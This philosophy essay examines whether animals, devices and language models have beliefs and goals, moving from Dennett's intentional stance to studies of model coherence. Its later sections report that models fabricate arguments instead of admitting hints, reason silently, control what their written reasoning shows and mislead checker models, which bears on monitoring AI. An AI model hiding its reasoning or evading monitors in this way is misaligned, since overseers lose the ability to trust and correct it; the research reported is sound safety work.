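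Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials, but they may not notice that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. Or suppose a woman on the telephone confirms that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian could predict this only by calculating the path of every vehicle the car might hit on the way. People can ignore the pattern the eavesdropper used, but whether it supports good predictions does not depend on them.

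That is a good reason to think the pattern is real, but it leaves open how rich a pattern must be before it amounts to belief. Dennett thinks no sharp boundary separates a thermostat from a person, though the difference of degree is enormous. He concedes that a simple thermostat has no concept of heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. But engineers could let it see when occupants are shivering, teach it enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and have it buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, and it would become clearer that its internal states were about the temperature of the room.

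Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter test. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. A physiologist might find nothing common to these episodes that sets them apart from the rest of the animal's behaviour, whereas "it was looking for food" unites them all. A simple thermostat presumably fails this test, because one mechanism explains every time it turns on the heating. The dog does much better, because it may find its bone by memory or by smell.

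### Using a norm to predict

Dennett's predictor relies on what a system ought to believe and want. This does not mean that she holds the system to that standard.

Dennett predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He works out the correct answer and assumes that most of them will want to get it right and will succeed. He needs no theory of how their minds work, and he would make the same prediction about any Martians he could talk to. He therefore says that such predictions have a "normative or logical basis" rather than an empirical one. Levi would object to using arithmetic both to predict the answers and to judge them, because he denied that principles of rationality can serve both purposes.

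But suppose one mathematician says thirty-four. The predictor expected thirty-five, so she lowers her estimate of him. A teacher who heard a pupil give the same answer would also compare it with thirty-five, but would tell the pupil to correct it. Successful prediction from the intentional stance shows that a system mostly does what a rational agent would do, but not that it would be fitting to ask the system for its reasons.

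Defenders of the deliberation requirement will say that a mere prediction leaves this out. Dennett thinks "believe the truth" is useless advice, because nobody can set out to believe only what is true, and telling people to believe only what they find convincing gives them no guidance. He treats norms as conditions for attributing beliefs at all, since there would be no point in attributing beliefs to a creature unless they were mostly true and it mostly acted on them. He adds that people who assert something take on a burden, because others may ask them for evidence that it is true and for signs in their behaviour that they believe it.

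Dennett can thus accept much of what Leite and Brandom say about adults who make claims, but he treats speech as an additional talent that only some believers have. A dog's belief can be false or badly supported even though the dog asserts nothing. Dennett can therefore hold a weak version of step 5, on which beliefs are open to some kind of normative evaluation even when the believer cannot defend them.

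### People who get their sums wrong

The intentional stance starts by assuming perfect rationality, but nobody is perfectly rational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, thinks this makes it a poor guide to what people ordinarily mean by "belief". Dennett had written that when a prediction based on this assumption fails, we look for missing information or unusual aims before we question the person's rationality. Stich imagines a boy at a lemonade stand giving him two cents too little in change, and says he would first assume the boy was not yet good at sums.

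We also explain mistakes by citing beliefs that people had but failed to use. For example, an astronaut might send his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. This explanation makes sense, but it could not apply to an ideally rational system, which would have drawn every conclusion that followed from its beliefs.

Stich's most interesting cases concern blame. Oscar is a safety engineer who failed to stop an operation that caused an explosion. His data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a warning, but nobody could have derived it until a professor proved the necessary theorem six months later. Otto had memorised the rule that he must evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He saw the light flash, but it never occurred to him to give the order. Each of them failed to draw a conclusion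 from what he knew, but only Oscar has an excuse. We judge them by what we could expect of someone like ourselves, not of an ideal reasoner. Levi thought this modest standard would leave nothing of interest.

Dennett says the predictor should revise her assumption of rationality downwards as circumstances require. Stich prefers this view to Dennett's frequent suggestion that we cannot coherently describe irrational beliefs at all. But Dennett had doubts about building human error into a theory of belief. He compared it to adding a rule to chess that counts a game as legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves.

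The comparison works for evaluation, since an illegal move is still illegal if players make it often. It fails for prediction, because a player predicting her opponent's moves should take into account how often he breaks the rules. Dennett's difficulty comes from using a single theory of rationality both to judge what a believer ought to think and to predict what it will think.

Dennett expects natural selection to have produced creatures that mostly believe what they should. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs over true ones. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything that looks similar will be wrong about many harmless foods, but it may live longer than one that reasons more carefully.

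Stich's best argument starts from Dennett's remark that our views about believers and moral agents would be upset if we learned that some apparent people were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich asks why they should be. The puppets would be as predictable as ever, so on Dennett's view they would still be believers. If we would stop regarding them as believers, belief must involve something about how a system produces its behaviour. Dennett could reply that the believer is the puppet together with its operator, but to find that out we would have to look beyond how well we can predict the puppet's behaviour.

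### Prediction as evidence of agency

A realist can accept Dennett's method without accepting his definition. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that needing the intentional stance to explain a system is evidence that the system is an agent, but does not make it one. He compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not itself the ability to drive. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains what they observe, but gravity would exist without their explanations.

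List uses this method to ask whether something has free will. In his view it does if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** There are different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A committee member who raises her arm to vote "yes" has causal control if she would not have raised it without intending to vote that way, and if the same intention would have led her to raise it in similar circumstances. The exact state of her neurons does not make the difference in this sense, because a slightly different state would have produced the same vote. Stich's puppets seem to lack causal control, since what they do depends on what the Martians intend.

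List argues that a system running on a deterministic program can still have the alternative possibilities that free will requires. A description of an agent leaves out most of the physical detail, so more than one thing can happen next given what the agent believes and wants, even if the full details of its circuits allow only one. Free will also does not require unpredictability. List's friends know that he always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, but he still chooses it.

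When we explain what an agent did, we assume that it had options, considered them in light of its goals, and chose one for that reason. In a note, List says that this consideration can range from slow and deliberative to fast and instinctive. His account therefore does not require full deliberation, and he thinks it plausible that great apes have free will. He adds that free will is a descriptive notion, while moral responsibility is a normative one. Responsibility also requires moral thought, which other animals largely lack. A creature can therefore have beliefs and desires and make choices without being morally responsible for those choices.

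List does not want chess computers or thermostats to qualify. He says we could describe a chess computer equally well as a device that turns each position into the next by a fixed rule, without mentioning choice. This argument is convincing for the thermostat. For the chess computer, the only practical way to state the rule may be to say that the computer picks the move with the highest value, and List admits that someone might regard this as describing a choice. He also says that a system may warrant the attribution if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible, and Dennett thought the best chess programs had reached that point by 1971.

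Whether a mechanical explanation is feasible depends on who is explaining, but this is less of a problem for List than for Dennett. If a cleverer engineer found a simple mechanical explanation of the computer, she would lose a piece of evidence that it was an agent, but the computer itself would not change. Still, we can check whether a driving licence is a good sign of driving ability by watching people drive, whereas to check whether explanatory need is a good sign of agency, we would have to find out whether the system has internal states that represent its situation and its goal and guide what it does.

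### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It estimates the probability that a system is an agent, described by what it is trying to achieve, rather than a device, described by how it responds to each input. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, since the wish would not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is on the "knife edge" because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The paper counts the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without searching ahead as a clear case for the intentional stance. A mechanical description of that part would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

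Their test uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation has three steps.

1. Take a large set of devices, each of which chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. Work out how probable the observed path is if one of these devices produced it, averaging over the set.
2. Do the same for a set of agents, each of which is trying to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move.
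3. Start with even odds. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then the second figure divided by the sum of both.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable on the agent hypothesis than on the device hypothesis, so the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9 per cent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times more probable on the device hypothesis. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36 still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

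Orseau and colleagues' method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. They point out that a simple turning rule explains its path, though one could also say that it wanted to avoid walls. Their set of possible goals contained only the four balloons, however, so the calculation could not have identified an agent with that goal. They acknowledge that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. The method also allows only two answers, agent or device. It gave a triangle that moved at random a 92 per cent chance of being a device, although neither hypothesis predicted its path well.

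### The mouse that avoids cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much it helps to predict a system by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and the idea is to assume nothing about the system except its goal and how good it is at achieving it.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. There is cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where it is and moves one way or the other. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To find out how goal-directed it is, we give getting the cheese a value of +1 and missing it a value of −1. We then build a family of imaginary mice, one for each level of success, each of which behaves as randomly as it can while succeeding that often.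 The probability that an imaginary mouse heads for the cheese is

e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how strongly the value of the cheese affects what it does. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. As β grows, it heads for the cheese more and more reliably, and if β is negative, it tends to go the other way.

The imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one also succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Its β is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, so e^β is 2 and the probability of success is 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.

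We measure how well it predicts the real mouse by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse does, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Someone who knew nothing about the mouse's goal would give each direction a probability of one half, for an average of ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If we overestimated the mouse's success rate as 90 per cent, the score would be only 0.15.

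The same calculation gives these scores for other mice.

| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | β of the best model | Average log probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80 per cent | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 20 per cent | −0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Never | minus infinity | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always gets it, because we can predict both perfectly once we know where the cheese is.

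Suppose the cheese is the only food in the corridor. The mouse that avoids it will starve, and a vet would say something was badly wrong with it. If the cheese is poisoned, the same mouse is doing exactly what it should. It scores 0.69 in both cases, because the score measures how closely its movements correspond to the position of the cheese, not whether they are good for the mouse.

MacDermott and colleagues note that they could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. The mouse that avoids cheese would then score −0.69. This would show that the mouse is bad at getting cheese, but not that it ought to get any.

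An observer who does not know what the mouse wants can try each goal that depends on whether it gets the cheese. The mouse could prefer having the cheese, prefer not having it or be indifferent. If it prefers not to have the cheese, it succeeds every time it avoids it. Any regular failure to achieve one goal can be a success at another, and we cannot tell which it is from prediction alone. Dennett would begin by assuming that the mouse wants food, because a mouse ought to want food. But this "ought" comes from what mice need. If the mouse kept avoiding the cheese, a good predictor would drop the assumption, while a vet would still judge that the mouse should eat.

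Perfect performance can also get different scores. In another experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a windy grid to a target without falling off a cliff. As the target grew from one square to four, the score of the best possible strategy fell, because more strategies would have reached the target anyway, so success was weaker evidence of aiming at it.

The measure gives a precise answer to the problem of the lectern. A system's score cannot exceed the sum of the logarithms of the number of options it has at each decision. The lectern only ever has one option, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so its score cannot exceed 0. But the problem returns if the observer allows goals that concern a system's own movements. Anything that behaves in a fixed way then gets the highest possible score, because some goal will consist in making exactly those movements.

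### How much depends on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score shows only how well a particular model fits a particular system.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so it scores 0 whether it searches every corner or wanders at random. They can reply that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, not the lack of a goal. That is fair, but it means that a system's goal may not be detectable from a single situation. If somebody has moved the bone, nothing the dog does under the oak will produce it. An observer can tell that the dog is after the bone only by considering other occasions, when the bone is still where the dog saw it go.

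Goals can also be more or less specific. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in a simple maze it would do the same thing in each case. Davidson raised a similar difficulty about how a dog thinks of a tree. With two mice, one may turn away from the cheese because it cannot smell it or because it is trying to mislead the other. To interpret either mouse, an observer has to consider what each expects of the other, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This is a serious practical problem, but a mouse may still have a goal that is hard to calculate.

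Dennett's reply to the Martians applies here too. People are free to choose which goals and actions to consider, but once they have chosen, it is a fact that a mouse with an 80 per cent success rate scores 0.19, whoever calculates it, just as the distance to a town depends on the starting point but not on who measures it. Dennett also accepts that two rival interpretations of a person may predict her equally well, and that there is then no fact about which is right. He thinks this hardly ever happens with creatures whose behaviour is as rich as ours.

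Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful if people state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Their examples undermine the hope that a score alone could reveal the one goal a system really has. The examples do not show that dogs and lecterns differ only in how we choose to look at them.

A comment on *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that even if treating a system as rational has predicted its behaviour in the circumstances we have observed, this gives us little reason to trust the strategy in very different ones. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own measure. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly as long as nothing else in the maze is yellow, but the prediction fails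 once someone adds a lemon.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 simple artificial neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals leave no distinctive trace inside a system, because many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. This conclusion is too strong, because the networks only had to sort points into two groups, which hardly amounts to having a goal, and comparing raw numbers may miss similarities in how the networks respond to inputs.

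Changing a system's situation is often more informative than observing it in the same one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate a system's true goals from those that only happen to fit its behaviour so far. Dickinson did something similar with rats when he devalued a reward and watched whether they kept pressing the lever. Before the reward was devalued, a rat that wanted the food and a rat that pressed out of habit could have received the same score.

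## Whether language models hold beliefs and act on the reasons they state

Dickinson had to infer what his rats wanted from whether they kept pressing a lever. A researcher studying a language model can also ask it directly. A language model is an artificial neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large body of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. If a model advises a doctor to test a patient for kidney disease, she can ask why, and it will give reasons in fluent English, reply to her objections and sometimes change its advice.

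The dog uses what it saw but cannot defend its choice of tree, and Brandom's parrot talks without using anything it says. A language model appears both to use information and to defend its answers in words, so it is a harder case than either. Philosophers who follow Dennett will ask whether we can predict what a model does by crediting it with beliefs. Those who follow Leite or Brandom will also ask whether the reasons it writes are connected to its answers.

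### One number behind sixteen answers

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of kidney disease at 60 per cent, then advises against a test it was told to recommend whenever the risk is above 20 per cent. It would be hard to say what the model believed about the patient. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how far models avoid this kind of incoherence by asking whether one number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could account for all of a model's answers about the same case.

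They put 500 cases to nine models in each of three domains:

- Should a patient from a US health survey have a test for chronic kidney disease?
- In a game of Werewolf, where most players are trying to work out who is secretly the werewolf, is a particular player the werewolf, and should the model vote to eliminate that player?
- Which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result, and which should researchers follow up first?

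Each case had 16 prompts: one for a probability, two for a rougher estimate in five categories, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the decision prompts included instructions about when to say yes, in three equivalent wordings. For example, a prompt could set a threshold of 20 per cent, describe a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20 per cent, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

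A single number can explain anything if nothing limits how it relates to the answers, because its decimal places could encode all sixteen of them. Smolin and Wilder therefore required the chance of a "yes" to rise with the model's degree of belief. Their formula is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)),

where z is the degree of belief and P is the probability that the model says yes. The number α reflects how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and β, which has to be positive, reflects how sharply its choice depends on its belief. When the right-hand side is 0, the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and the value of z at that point is its threshold.

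The table shows how often two imaginary models would say yes if each had the threshold it was told to have and gave the patient a 30 per cent chance of having the disease.

| Threshold in the instructions | "Yes" if β is 2 | "Yes" if β is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 per cent | 42 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 75 per cent | over 99 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 94 per cent | over 99 per cent |
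| 5 per cent | 99 per cent | over 99 per cent |

The model with the higher β comes close to applying a fixed rule. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger real models behaved more like this.

They estimated α and β for each prompt from most of the cases and held out a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred the model's degree of belief from its answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. In another version, they did the reverse.

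For the strongest models, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. If a model recommended a test for one patient but not another, the prediction should have given the first patient the higher chance of a "yes". Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers. Weaker models did much worse, even though Smolin and Wilder left out any case in which a model gave fewer than sixteen usable answers. This removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the weaker models.

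The predictions did not detectably improve when each model was given two numbers per case instead of one, or when the curves could bend more freely.

### How far the predictions travel

A formula fitted to a model's past bets might merely summarise how it responds to the word "bet". Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted the formula to two of the three wordings and used it to predict decisions in the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then changed the wording and the domain together. For the strongest models, the predictions remained highly accurate and almost always ranked a "yes" above a "no". Someone who had only seen such a model deal with werewolves and experiments could predict which patients it would test, once she had inferred from some of its other answers how likely it thought the disease was. Predictions about weaker models became much less accurate.

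The strongest models were also good at reporting their own degree of belief. Asking for a single probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success of using all the other answers. Weaker models often had different thresholds for equivalent instructions, and many needed to be surer before accepting a bet than before following a rule stated as a percentage. Smolin and Wilder still think it useful to credit these models with degrees of belief, because their answers to every wording rise and fall with the same underlying number, even if they do not convert that number into a decision as instructed.

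This is better evidence than a chess program's moves, because the same probability estimate has to explain a forecast, a vote and a wager. But it is evidence of coherence, and a model could be coherent and wrong, like the mouse that always avoids cheese. A model that gave every healthy patient a 90 per cent chance of disease, and acted accordingly, could score as well as an accurate one. The score also doesn't depend on whether the model had good grounds for its estimate.

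An ordinary risk calculator with a fixed threshold would also get a perfect score on the kidney test, and few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. The calculator could not pass a similar test on a game of Werewolf, or work out from a description of a bet what its threshold should be. For Dennett, as with his improved thermostat, success across many tasks would count for more than a high score on any one of them. Davidson and Brandom would also want the model to have beliefs about what kidneys are and what follows when they fail, and sixteen questions about one probability barely test for these.

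The experiment also reveals little about desire, since the instructions usually supply the goal. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Answering that sceptic requires a theory of what belief is.

### What different theories of belief imply

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the main theories to what they call language agents, which are language models inside a larger program that gives them a memory and lets them plan. Their example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records each inhabitant's observations in a file, and a language model reads the relevant entries, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One inhabitant, whose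 goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions.

The theories differ in how much they require of such an agent.

| Theory | What it takes to have a belief or desire | What follows for language agents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | A tendency to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | They have both, and simpler systems may too |
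| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as rational in the light of the belief or desire | They have both |
| Representationalism | An inner item that has a meaning and affects behaviour roughly as common sense expects | They have both |
| Functionalism based on common sense | A state that plays the part common sense gives to beliefs or desires | They have both |
| Functionalism based on human psychology | A state that plays the part scientists find beliefs or desires playing in people | They may have neither |
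| Wide dispositionalism | Tendencies to act, think and have conscious experiences | They are borderline believers if they are not conscious |
| Hedonic theory of desire | A tendency to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be so | They have no desires if they are not conscious |

None of these theories requires a believer to be able to defend what it believes. The party planner's behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party, which is enough for an interpretationist to attribute beliefs to it. A representationalist would point to the sentences about the party in the agent's file, which affect what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent's language of thought is English.

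A shopping list on a fridge may seem to be a counterexample to that conclusion. It has a meaning and causes somebody to buy milk, but the fridge does not want milk. The list affects what happens only because a person who already has beliefs and desires reads it. In Smallville the reader is the language model, which is part of the agent, so the comparison fails if the model understands what it reads. Much then depends on the language model itself, about which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less confident. They doubt that a language model without such a program around it has desires stable enough to make it an agent.

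Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also reply to the theories that require consciousness. If intelligent aliens arrived, they argue, we could plausibly find out what the aliens believed and wanted while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. On most theories of belief, something can have beliefs without being conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave open whether language agents are conscious.

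They propose, in a condition that bears on Stich's puppets, that a thing has no beliefs if each of its actions happens because somebody else has thoughts about that action, as a puppeteer does about a marionette. They infer that Microsoft has no real beliefs, since a lawyer who files a lawsuit for the company is thinking about the company's action. Levi, who credited firms with commitments, would disagree. The condition does not rule out the party planner having beliefs, because its designers gave it the goal but did not think about each invitation.

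Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, looks for beliefs inside the language model. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep, and she may actively judge that it is when somebody asks. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would store a standing belief in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and an active judgement in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes a text. He stresses that finding a concept inside a network does not show that the system has a belief, because a system that represents banks refusing loans to some group might believe that this happens, want it to happen, or merely be supposing it.

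Chalmers avoids arguing about whether machines have minds by introducing "generalized propositional attitudes", which include the representations and goals of very simple systems. Even a thermostat may have them, since it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Someone who accepts step 6 of the argument, that non-deliberating systems have beliefs only in a manner of speaking, can accept this too, by treating talk of these attitudes as that manner of speaking. But if the attitudes explain what a system does as well as beliefs would, she has to say what a full belief adds. The obvious candidate is that a full belief is open to a demand for justification.

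### The model, the conversation or the character

All the inhabitants of Smallville run on the same language model, but one of them knows about the party before another has heard of it, so the knowledge cannot belong to the shared model. The believer here seems to be the agent made up of the model, the program and one inhabitant's file.

Similarly, when millions of people talk to one model, every conversation draws on the same information from training, but what the user tells the model and what it writes as it thinks differ. Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without stating a probability, then asked for the probability several times, continuing from each piece of reasoning. With 30 cases, this produced 750 answers from each model in each domain.

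A model's answers to the same case were more alike when they continued from the same reasoning, and typically about half of the variation in them depended on the reasoning that came before. In a game of Werewolf, for example, a model might focus on how quickly a player accused somebody in one line of reasoning and on how that player voted in another, and end up with different degrees of suspicion. Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's decisions to some extent from answers that followed different reasoning, but they usually did better with answers that followed the same reasoning as the decision.

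So it is useful for some purposes to say what the model believes, and for others what it believes in this conversation. A belief might also be attributed to the character or persona that a model adopts. Suppose a user asks a model to play a doctor of 1850 who thinks that bad air causes cholera. It may recommend opening the windows and say there is no point in boiling the water. The doctor's belief predicts these answers better than the model's medical knowledge does. But an actor could play the same part without sharing the doctor's belief. He would still boil the water if his own child fell ill, and one could look for a similar difference in the model by giving it a real patient to advise. Smolin and Wilder mention personas as a possibility but did not test them. To do so with their method, they would only have to check whether a belief inferred from answers within the role predicted answers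 outside it.

What counts as a change of mind also depends on who the believer is. If a doctor persuades a model that a guideline is out of date, her colleague may still get the old advice in a separate conversation an hour later. Anna would be inconsistent if she gave up her belief in the suspect's innocence while talking to one colleague and then asserted it to the next. With a model, it is unclear whether the two conversations involve a single party that has contradicted itself.

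### When a stated reason makes a difference

Reliabilists hold that a model's written defence of its beliefs does not affect whether they are justified. Leite, by contrast, requires a stated reason to help explain what the speaker believes and does, which suggests two conditions for deliberation in the full sense.

Suppose a model that manages prescriptions orders an antibiotic and cites a laboratory report that shows an infection. If the model is acting on that reason, it would not have ordered the drug had the report been negative and nothing else supported the order. A good objection also has to change what the model does. If somebody tells it that the laboratory swapped two samples, it should cancel the order, not just write that it was mistaken. It should keep the order if the objection is irrelevant, such as a complaint about the report's typeface, because a model that gives way to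 every objection is no more guided by reasons than one that gives way to none.

Neither condition requires the model to describe its own workings accurately. A March 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

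The model's explanation is false as an account of what happened in the network, but it is a good reason to think that the answer is 95. The inner workings could explain the answer without being what the model would cite to defend it, as in Leite's example of seeing where a ball will land. But the school method had no part in producing the answer, and the arithmetic example leaves open whether the model would have given up 95 if it had found a mistake in the carrying. Without evidence that it would have, its explanation resembles those of the shoppers who praised the weave of identical stockings.

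A second set of experiments tested whether models mention what influenced them. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, reports that in April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. Both models wrote out a chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before its final answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead of mentioning the hint.

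Such an experiment depends on knowing when a model has relied on a hint. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares the model's answers to each question with and without the hint. If the answer changes, the hint made the difference, whatever reasons the model gave.

A model can leave out a hint and still give reasons that affect its answer. A student who glimpses "B" on an answer sheet may look for an argument for B, find one and be convinced by it. She has concealed where she got the idea, but she might still change her answer if somebody refuted the argument. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026, as Exame reports, that a hint can influence the steps a model writes even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of mentioning the hint counted as faithful on other measures. The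 2025 percentages therefore probably overstate how often the written reasoning played no part in the answer. The new findings do not explain away the arguments that models made up for wrong answers, since the models could have argued just as easily for another answer if the hint had pointed to it.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

The models in those experiments are now old, and newer ones depend less on writing things down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their developers release them. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a decline in several properties that let an overseer catch a system misbehaving. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

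In one of their tests, a model had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about six minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces this ability partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better after that stage can later do more without written reasoning, and some changes to a network's design have the same effect. draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with prediction. If the link holds, the ability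 will keep growing as developers make better models, even if nobody wants it to.

A doctor who thinks in silence is still deliberating, so a model that solves a problem without writing anything might be too. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, there is good reason to think the steps contribute to its answer, as they do in long multiplication on paper. If it could have solved the problem anyway, the steps may only present an answer it had already reached. Models used to need written steps to solve the 40-minute problems, but they no longer do.

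Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities published a test with more than 13,000 tasks in which a model must solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models succeeded between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra later succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time with reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found a similar improvement when it told models to leave something out, although they could rarely do so over tens of thousands of words.

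This ability is not evidence against deliberation, since people can also think about something without mentioning it. If anything, a speaker who chooses which considerations to state is more like Leite's adult than one who blurts out whatever occurs to her. But a reader therefore can't tell from the text alone which considerations influenced the model. AISI tested what models could do when instructed and gave no figures for how often they leave considerations out in ordinary use.

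Written reasoning can also mislead the reader. Exame describes a simulation in which AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of what GPT-6 Astra had done. The checker missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, and OpenAI has not published the number of records. A plausible justification may have led the checker to accept the violation. If so, in Brandom's terms, the checker credited the other model with an entitlement it did not have. By contrast, in earlier research by OpenAI, checkers that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

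The connection between a model's reasoning and its answers also depends on training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a way to strengthen it. They and their colleagues rewarded models for writing reasoning that made the models' own output easier to predict. They first tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to get past a monitor. The reasoning of all three became more revealing.

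A reason can predict an answer without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. If something hidden in the network determined both the reasoning and the answer, training might make the two agree without giving the reasoning any more influence over the answer. Bakker and Anwar also report that the written reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which is closer to what Leite requires. Their results count against the idea that the nature of language models settles whether their stated reasons influence their answers.

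### Can an objection change a model's mind?

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that no objection typed into a chat could be a model's reason for changing its answer. They are replying to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who hold that language models do not think. Stoljar and Zhang argue that the models would be rational if they thought, but that they are not rational because the only premises available to them concern statistical patterns among words. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that a student who makes a bad inference has still made an inference, so a thinker can be irrational. They suspect that language models think only by associating one thing with another, and are neither rational nor irrational.

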